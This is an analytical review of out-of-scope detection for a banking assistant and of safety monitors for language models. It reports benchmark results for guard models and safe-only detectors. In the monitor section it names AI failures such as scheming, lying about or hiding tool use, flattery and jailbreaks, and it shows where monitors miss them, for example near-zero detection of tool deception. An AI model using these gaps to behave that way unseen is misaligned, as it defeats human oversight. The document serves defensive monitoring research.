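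Sending every message to the fine-tuned language model worked no better than sending only the doubtful ones. On three public datasets, the average F1 was 0.757 with full routing and 0.761 with a threshold that held some messages back. Any such system can miss an outlier that the first stage classifies as ordinary. If the first stage places "Please freeze my account" among the messages about blocked accounts, it never reaches the language model.

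### Small boundaries around each intent

Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, avoid the large model altogether. They turn each message into 384 numbers with MiniLM, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters, which they leave untrained. They then split each intent's training messages into two clusters, since customers may phrase the same request in quite different ways, and give each cluster a radius:

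$$r=\mu+\lambda\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's messages to its centre, and $\lambda$ sets how wide the boundary is. A message's OOD score is its smallest ratio of distance to radius over all clusters, and the detector rejects messages that score above 1.

Suppose three messages lie at distances of 2, 3 and 4 from their centre. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 0.82, so with $\lambda$ at 0.5 the radius is 3.41. A new message at a distance of 3.6 scores 1.06, and the detector rejects it. With $\lambda$ at 1 the radius grows to 3.82, the same message scores 0.94, and the detector accepts it.

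Xu and colleagues tested the method by treating only some of the intents as known. The table compares its results on CLINC150 with those of DA-ADB, an earlier method that learns one boundary per intent.

| Share of intents known | Out-of-scope F1, MiniLM | Out-of-scope F1, DA-ADB | Known-intent F1, MiniLM | Known-intent F1, DA-ADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.0% | 93.2% | 71.8% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
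| 75% | 87.1% | 86.0% | 66.3% | 88.4% |

The gains were larger on Banking77, a set of 77 closely related banking intents. With three quarters of the intents known, the out-of-scope F1 was 86.5%, compared with 69.4%.

Xu and colleagues take the decline down the second column as a sign that known intents overlap more with the outliers as their number grows. The falling share of outliers among the test messages could equally explain it. If all intents are equally common, three quarters of the test messages in the first row are outliers, and a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 86%. The F1 of a detector that always catches 95% of outliers and wrongly flags 10% of supported requests would fall from 96% in the first row to 84% in the last.

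The known-intent scores are a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues attribute them to the small language models that sort the accepted messages, and suggest replacing those models. But false alarms also lower these scores, so the boundaries may be part of the cause.

The method is label-only, since it clusters each intent's messages separately. However, Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope messages to choose $\lambda$, so their published results are not strictly label-only. At run time, the detector encodes the message and measures its distance to two centres per intent, or 300 centres for all of CLINC150. Including the models that sort the accepted messages, the system has about 160 million parameters.

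### Reading the assistant's hidden states

If the assistant is itself a language model, a detector can reuse the model's computations from processing the request. SCOPE, the conformal system by Li and colleagues, trains a linear classifier on the hidden state of the request's last token. It tries every layer and keeps the one that best separates supported requests from a sample of real outliers, which makes SCOPE an outlier-trained detector. It then sets the threshold using only supported requests, so that it wrongly flags about 5% of them.

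Reading the hidden state raised the time for one pass through the model only slightly, from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds. This excludes the search for the best layer, which happens once before launch.

The table shows what happened when the outliers in use differed from those in training to various degrees.

| Supported inputs | Training outliers | Test inputs | AUROC | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
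| Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Text for translation | 100% | 100% |
| CLINC150 travel requests | Other CLINC150 requests | CLINC150 banking requests | 98% | 94% |
| Newsgroup posts | Short questions | Sentence pairs | 75% | 40% |
| 38 Banking77 intents | Other Banking77 intents | The 39 remaining intents | 45% | 4% |

In the last row, SCOPE rejected unsupported banking requests no more often than it would reject supported ones. But in a separate comparison with Llama 2, Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.8% for SCOPE on Banking77, against 67.1% for the Mahalanobis distance and 46.8% for MSP. It is unclear why the results differ so much. A bank would be wise to plan for the worse result until it has tested the detector on its own requests.

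SCOPE also keeps a running measure of evidence that the traffic as a whole has changed. It starts at 1, and at the default settings each rejection multiplies it by 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each acceptance by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. If the first three queries are all rejected, it reaches 216. If the true rejection rate stays at or below the calibrated level, the chance that the measure ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often someone checks it.

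This test suits a stream made up mostly of outliers, such as when another company's website sends its customers to the wrong assistant. It doesn't help when a few outliers are mixed in with normal messages, because at these settings the evidence grows on average only if SCOPE rejects more than about 15% of messages. On a day when 2% of messages are outliers and SCOPE rejects 6.1% of all messages, the evidence shrinks on average.

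The sparse-autoencoder detector by Shaheen and Mendelson uses the same kind of internal activity without outliers or labels. The order in which features appear across layers affects how well it works. An early version that only checked whether a text's features were new had an average AUROC of 84.5%, which rose to 91.6% when the check covered pairs of features in neighbouring layers.

Using the smaller Gemma 2 model, the final version had an AUROC between 91.7% and 98.5% on four sources of far outliers when newsgroup posts were the supported text. It did just as well on two collections of requests to digital assistants, with 95.3% on ROSTD and 97.0% on SNIPS, although those outliers are near. But its AUROC was only 73.9% on CLINC150, where a threshold that caught 95% of the outliers would also flag 83% of supported requests.

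The number and narrowness of the intents seem to matter more to this detector than the label "near". Using a larger model doesn't reliably improve detection, since it raised the AUROC on CLINC150 to 83.6% but lowered it on SNIPS to 90.0%. At run time, the detector has to pass each covered layer's activations through a separate sparse autoencoder.

### When customers change what they ask and how they ask it

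These figures were all measured at one point in time. Arora and colleagues tested what happens when the source of the messages changes, using prompts built on examples from a shopping assistant to classify questions from a shopping forum. Claude 3 Haiku had caught 59% of the assistant's out-of-scope messages but caught only 2 of the forum's 56 (4%). Mistral Large, another language model, fell from 62% to 15 of 56 (27%). The forum sample is small, but the drops are too large to be chance.

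New wording causes the opposite error, in which the detector rejects supported requests. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 supported banking requests without changing their intent. SCOPE's linear classifier rejected 13% of the paraphrases, above the 5% it was calibrated for. When they replaced the linear classifier with the Mahalanobis distance, which had done better on the unsupported banking intents, the detector rejected nearly all of the paraphrases. The conformal limit on false alarms applies only while requests keep the style of the calibration messages, so these results don't contradict it. But customers increasingly ask chatbots to write their messages, and a bank's detector could reject large numbers of those customers' supported requests.

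### Adding an intent

If the bank later decides to answer questions about due dates, any classifier with a fixed list of intents has no output for the new one. Rodrigues and Vas divided CLINC150 into two imaginary apps with 75 intents each and trained RoBERTa on the first. It was right 96.8% of the time on that app and never on the second, because it had no outputs for the second app's intents. Claude reached 93.9% when given only the second app's list of intents.

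With the MiniLM method, the bank could add two clusters for the new intent without changing the encoder, though the models that sort the accepted messages would need retraining. UDRIL's language model uses written descriptions of the intents, and its developers found that it handles changes to these descriptions. But its candidates come from the first-stage classifier, so it can't select an intent that the classifier wasn't trained on.

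A prompt is the quickest to change, but findings by Arora and colleagues suggest that each addition may make the remaining outliers slightly harder to spot. With any method, the bank also has to add due-date messages to its calibration set. Until then, its calculated false-alarm rate leaves out customers who use the new service.

A detector trained on outliers has a further problem because its outlier file probably contains hundreds of messages like "When is my bill due?", all marked for rejection. If nobody removes them, the next round of training will teach the model to reject the requests that the bank has just started to support.

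### When rejections become training data

A detector's data class can change as more data becomes available. The bank might launch with only unsorted messages and a label-free detector, then switch to a label-only one once staff have sorted the messages into intents. After a few months it has a log of rejected requests, and training on them makes the detector outlier-trained. However, the log is an unrepresentative sample of outliers, because it contains only requests that the old detector rejected.

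Most of the messages in the log may not be outliers. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, 490 of the 610 alarms were normal messages. If the bank trained on the log without checking it, the new detector would mainly learn to repeat the old one's false alarms.

Checking the alarms solves that problem but leaves another. Suppose customers send 1,000 outliers in a month, half general questions and half near misses such as the one about the due date. The last column gives the share a newly trained detector would catch.

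| Kind of outlier | Sent | Flagged by the old detector and logged | Caught by the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 500 | 450 | 98% |
| Near misses | 500 | 100 | 50% |

Near misses are half of the outliers but only 18% of the log, so the new detector is trained mostly on easy outliers. It appears to catch 89% of outliers when tested on messages from the log, but the true figure is 74%. The gap may be even larger, because the log includes only the near misses that the old detector caught.

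Customers may also reword a rejected request until it gets through, and the log then records the failed attempts but not the one that succeeded. Li and colleagues tested SCOPE on fixed collections of messages in shuffled order, and warn that real traffic may change over time and in response to how the service routes it.

The bank can correct for the selection by having staff also read a random sample of the accepted messages. If they read one in twenty, they should find about 2 or 3 of the 50 general questions that got through and 20 of the 400 near misses. The bank can then count each of these twenty times in both training and testing, which restores the two kinds to roughly their true proportions. Staff would have to read 2,000 of the 40,000 messages accepted each month to find about 22 outliers.

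## Safety monitors for large language models

A safety monitor checks conversations between a language model and its users and flags harmful ones, such as one in which the model helps someone commit fraud. One kind of monitor, the guard model, is trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Another kind is trained only on safe conversations and flags whatever departs from them. The argument for the second kind is that nobody can list every harm in advance.

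If safe conversations are the in-distribution data, unsafe examples act as known outliers. A guard model trained on both is therefore outlier-trained, like the two-way classifier that separates banking messages from failed ones. A detector trained only on safe conversations is label-free, or label-only if it also uses labels such as each conversation's topic. This classification is imperfect because "unsafe" and "out-of-distribution" are different properties. For example, a fraudulent request is unsafe, but it is not unusual for a guard model that trained on hundreds of similar ones.

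### Unsafe messages and unfamiliar ones

Suppose the bank's assistant has trained only on English messages.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "Change my PIN" | The same request in Swahili |
| Harmful | "Send my wife's statements to my new address", from a man she is hiding from | A request for help with a type of fraud that first appeared last week |

A safe-only detector should flag the right-hand column, but the bank wants to catch the bottom row. The request in Swahili would be a false alarm. The request for the statements would probably pass, because customers make the same request in the same words every day. A guard model might miss it too, since the harm depends on facts outside the message.

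Labelled examples can teach a monitor that strange wording is not always harmful. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a monitor trained on such examples, a small classifier whose input is 4,096 numbers from the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. One of its datasets has 261,000 prompts, including harmless ones that resemble attacks. A detector trained only on safe prompts could also use those harmless ones, but it might then accept the real attacks they resemble.

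The usual objection to guard models is that they detect only the harms in their training data. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful reasoning by language models, claims that no monitor, whatever its design, can detect a type of harm that its categories leave out. This is plausible for a guard that has to name the category, but a guard that only separates safe from unsafe might still detect a new harm that resembles one in its training data.

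### Failures missing from a guard's training

Existing guard models have been trained on so much safety data that a failure absent from it would be hard to find. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own guards on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD, provides 85,164 training conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The training set excludes seven kinds of failure, which are used as tests.

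They combined each guard with OOD detectors by adding the scores:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

Suppose a deceptive reply gets −1 from the guard and 90 from the OOD detector, while an ordinary safe reply gets −3 and 60. Multiplying the OOD score by $\lambda = 0.1$ and adding it to the guard score gives totals of 8 and 3, so a threshold of 7 flags only the deceptive reply. Feng and colleagues chose the largest $\lambda$ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so they did not use the new failures to set it.

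One OOD detector measures perplexity under a language model fine-tuned on safe conversations. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance of the guard's features from those of safe conversations. The table gives the share of failures caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with the threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
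|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about a missing or failed software tool | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
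| Average of the seven new kinds | 31.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard and 45.7% with both detectors, but those include the familiar kinds.

The guard caught most of the controlling replies without having been trained on any, so the claim in *HarmThoughts* is too strong for this kind of guard. But it was almost useless on tool deception and insecure code, and the OOD detectors hardly helped, even though Feng and colleagues had included insecure code as a highly OOD case. This weakens the argument that a detector of unfamiliar inputs will catch what a guard misses.

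They offer an explanation for each detector. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a false claim that a tool worked, which may take up only a few words, raises it less than flattery, which affects many words. The Mahalanobis distance depends on the guard's features, which may lose distinctions that did not matter in training. Label-only detectors have the same problem with new classes.

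### A small guard against a large one

Among the Qwen2.5 models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters and both OOD detectors caught 36.7% of failures on average, while a guard with 32 billion parameters caught 36.0% on its own. These averages again include the familiar kinds of failure. The small guard with detectors did better on jailbreaks and scheming but worse on controlling replies, catching 74.2% of them compared with 86.3% for the large guard.

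The result did not hold for Gemma 2. The smallest guard with both detectors averaged 34.8%, while the largest guard alone averaged 40.4%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit the largest Gemma model. If so, better settings would widen its lead over the small system.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. With Gemma 2 9B, the Mahalanobis detector raised the guard's average by about one point when the monitor flagged 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, and by twelve points when it flagged 2%.

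False alarms on unfamiliar harmless conversations are a much larger problem. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the 1% threshold. The guard alone flagged none of them, the guard with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The Mahalanobis combination had caught only 1.8% of the insecure code, so it responded far more strongly to a change of language than to a serious failure.

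Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false alarm rate on Swahili to 7.6% without changing the average share of failures it caught. This is an easy fix for a developer who has noticed the problem, but the next unfamiliar language or subject may need its own examples.

Suppose that each day 100,000 harmless conversations arrive in an unfamiliar language and 1,000 others contain new failures, split evenly among the seven kinds. Adding the Mahalanobis detector would catch 68 more failures and raise 98,400 more false alarms. The repair would reduce those extra false alarms to 7,600.

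Another option is to train the guard on more kinds of unsafe examples. Feng and colleagues trained guards on six of the seven new failures and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained six separate guards on one extra failure each and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. With Gemma 2 2B, the guard trained on six failures caught 70% of scheming, compared with 36% for the six separate guards combined. For flattery, the figures were 43% and 50%, though the six guards combined could also raise more false alarms. Transfer from known outliers to unknown ones is therefore as uneven here as it was for images.

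### Learning only from safe text

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces T3, a detector that uses no unsafe examples and flags prompts that fall outside the typical range of safe ones. Three pretrained encoders each turn the prompt into features, and T3 takes four measurements in each set. It then uses a one-class support vector machine or a Gaussian mixture model to learn which combinations of the twelve measurements are normal for safe prompts.

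One of the four measurements is whether the new prompt lies in the neighbourhood of any safe prompt, and another is how many such neighbourhoods it lies in. Suppose there is one feature, the safe prompts lie at 1, 2 and 4, and each neighbourhood reaches as far as the nearest other safe prompt. The neighbourhood of the prompt at 2 then runs from 1 to 3. It includes a new prompt at 2.5, but a new prompt at 9 is outside the neighbourhoods of all three safe prompts.

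The other two measurements depend on which safe prompts fall within a neighbourhood around the new prompt. This neighbourhood extends as far as the nearest other prompt under test. If the prompt at 9 is tested with one at 9.1, its neighbourhood is too small to contain any safe prompts. If the only other test prompt is at 2.5, the neighbourhood is much larger and includes the safe prompt at 4. The same prompt therefore looks more normal when it is tested without similar prompts.

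Ganguly and colleagues say that their FPR95 is the share of safe prompts wrongly flagged, but their figures fit the other convention, the share of harmful prompts accepted, so the table treats them that way. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, they report 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Another test, with 600 harmful prompts and 1,500 safe ones, shows the same pattern.

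| Harmful prompts | T3, one-class support vector machine | Best other system tested |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Hateful and offensive posts (Davidson) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Harmful instructions (AdvBench) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Harmful requests (BeaverTails) | 87.6% | 72.7% |
| Harmful requests (XSTest) | 87.6% | 73.8% |

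The successes on offensive posts are weaker evidence than they seem because the safe prompts in these tests were held-out instructions to an assistant, while the harmful ones came from other datasets. A detector could do well by distinguishing social-media posts from instructions, but it would then flag harmless posts too. On BeaverTails and XSTest, where this distinction is less useful, T3 accepted most of the harmful requests.

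T3's performance also depends on testing many prompts together. When Ganguly and colleagues removed the two measurements that use other test prompts, the share of harmful prompts that T3 accepted rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35% on four benchmarks. A single harmful request in a day's ordinary traffic may have no close neighbours, unlike a comment in a benchmark full of toxic ones.

Some of the tests also treat unusual prompts as harmful. On WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues counted every prompt written in the style of an attack as harmful, even those labeled harmless. A detector therefore gets credit for flagging harmless prompts that look unusual, which the Swahili test counts as a false alarm. They also tested T3 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, after training it on 3,500 other prompts from the same set. The result cannot show how many OR-Bench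 prompts T3 would flag after training on ordinary text.

The best evidence for T3 is the test with 46 harmful requests disguised as innocent questions, of which it accepted only two. But when Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an assistant, as safe data and the rejected replies as harmful data, every method had an AUROC of about 50%. The preferred replies also contained a lot of toxic language, so a model of "safe" text built from them was bound to include it.

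### False alarms in harmless new domains

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) directly measured false alarms on new subjects in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. Their detectors take a language model's activations at the end of its reply and use a sparse autoencoder to break them into 16,384 features. Similar safe inputs tend to activate the same small group of features, so a detector can ignore most of the others.

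The simpler version, FreqMask-KM, sorts the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and keeps the 25 to 400 features that are active most often. It then adds up the differences between a new input and the nearest cluster's centre. If the centre has values of 2, 0 and 1 on three of these features and the input has 2.5, 3 and 1, those features contribute 3.5 to the OOD score. The other version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which features to keep for each cluster and uses reconstruction error as its score.

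Chen and colleagues trained the detectors on about 165,000 safe examples, including mathematics, programming and general instructions. The unsafe test data were harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table gives the range across the five larger language models they tested.

| Detector | AUROC | Unsafe examples caught at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 85.6–93.7% | 26–68% |
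| LearnedMask-LoRA | 89.6–91.9% | 45–72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.3–91.4% | 41–64% |
| Classifier trained on unsafe examples | 97.2–99.3% | 91–96% |

They attribute the AUROC gap of four to eight points to not knowing the unsafe data in advance. The gap looks much larger at a threshold an operator might use, where LearnedMask-LoRA missed 28% to 55% of unsafe examples and the trained classifier missed less than 10%. However, the classifier had trained on the same kinds of harm, so this comparison measures the disadvantage of training only on safe data when the harms are familiar to the classifier. It does not show which detector would do better on a harm new to both.

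The training data and the method of choosing settings also helped the safe-only results. The safe training data included the harmless parts of the same benchmarks and the models' own refusals of the attacks. Chen and colleagues chose the detectors' settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples.

The test on harmless new domains used 10,042 everyday descriptions from HellaSwag and 43,835 harmless conversations from HH-RLHF, with the threshold still set to flag 5% of familiar safe examples. The table gives FreqMask-KM's results for all six language models, before and after calibration.

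| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless new examples flagged | 12–92% | 0.2–4.1% |
| Unsafe examples caught | 0–30% | 68–98% |
| AUROC, with both kinds of safe example | 26.5–75.0% | 96.2–98.6% |

Before calibration, the detector often scored harmless conversations as more abnormal than harmful ones. The share of unsafe examples it caught is also hard to reconcile with the main tests, where it caught at least a quarter with every model.

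The calibration gives each cluster its own adjustment. Unsafe examples and harmless new ones tend to fall in different clusters, so the same raw score can indicate an unsafe input in one cluster and a harmless input in another. Suppose two inputs both score 5. The first is in a cluster where most labelled examples are unsafe, and calibration adds 2, for a total of 7. The second is in a cluster of mostly harmless examples, and calibration subtracts 6, for a total of −1. A single threshold can then flag the first and accept the second. The full method also rescales the scores within each cluster.

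The detector used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the harmless new data, or about 3,100 and 540 examples. Even with around ten of each, the AUROC was between 73% and 89%. But these examples came from the same sources as the test data, and using them makes the detector outlier-trained. The low false-alarm rates therefore apply to two domains the detector had already seen, and the rates might be high again in a third.

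Chen and colleagues do not recommend safe-only detectors as replacements for guard models. They warn that an operator troubled by false alarms may loosen the threshold and let more harmful conversations through.

### What the underlying model already knows

A detector trained only on safe text may still rely on a language model that has learned about harm. Chen and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models, and instruction tuning commonly includes training to refuse harmful requests. The models' activations may therefore separate harmful from harmless conversations before the detector is trained. Several test datasets had also been public for years before the newest models were released, so their pretraining data could have included these datasets.

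MOOD controls for the first problem by restricting the later training, but its failures are not new to the pretrained models either. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because guards learn from the later training which behaviour is acceptable. The guard's near-zero results on tool deception partly support this argument, since whatever the model had read about deception did not help it there.

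In tests with Gemma 2 9B, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar failures, the combined monitor caught 39.4% of failures when the Mahalanobis detector used features from the original pretrained model, barely more than the guard's 38.8%. It caught 44.8% when the detector used features from the guard. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar harms therefore depended on features that the guard had learned from labelled examples of familiar ones.
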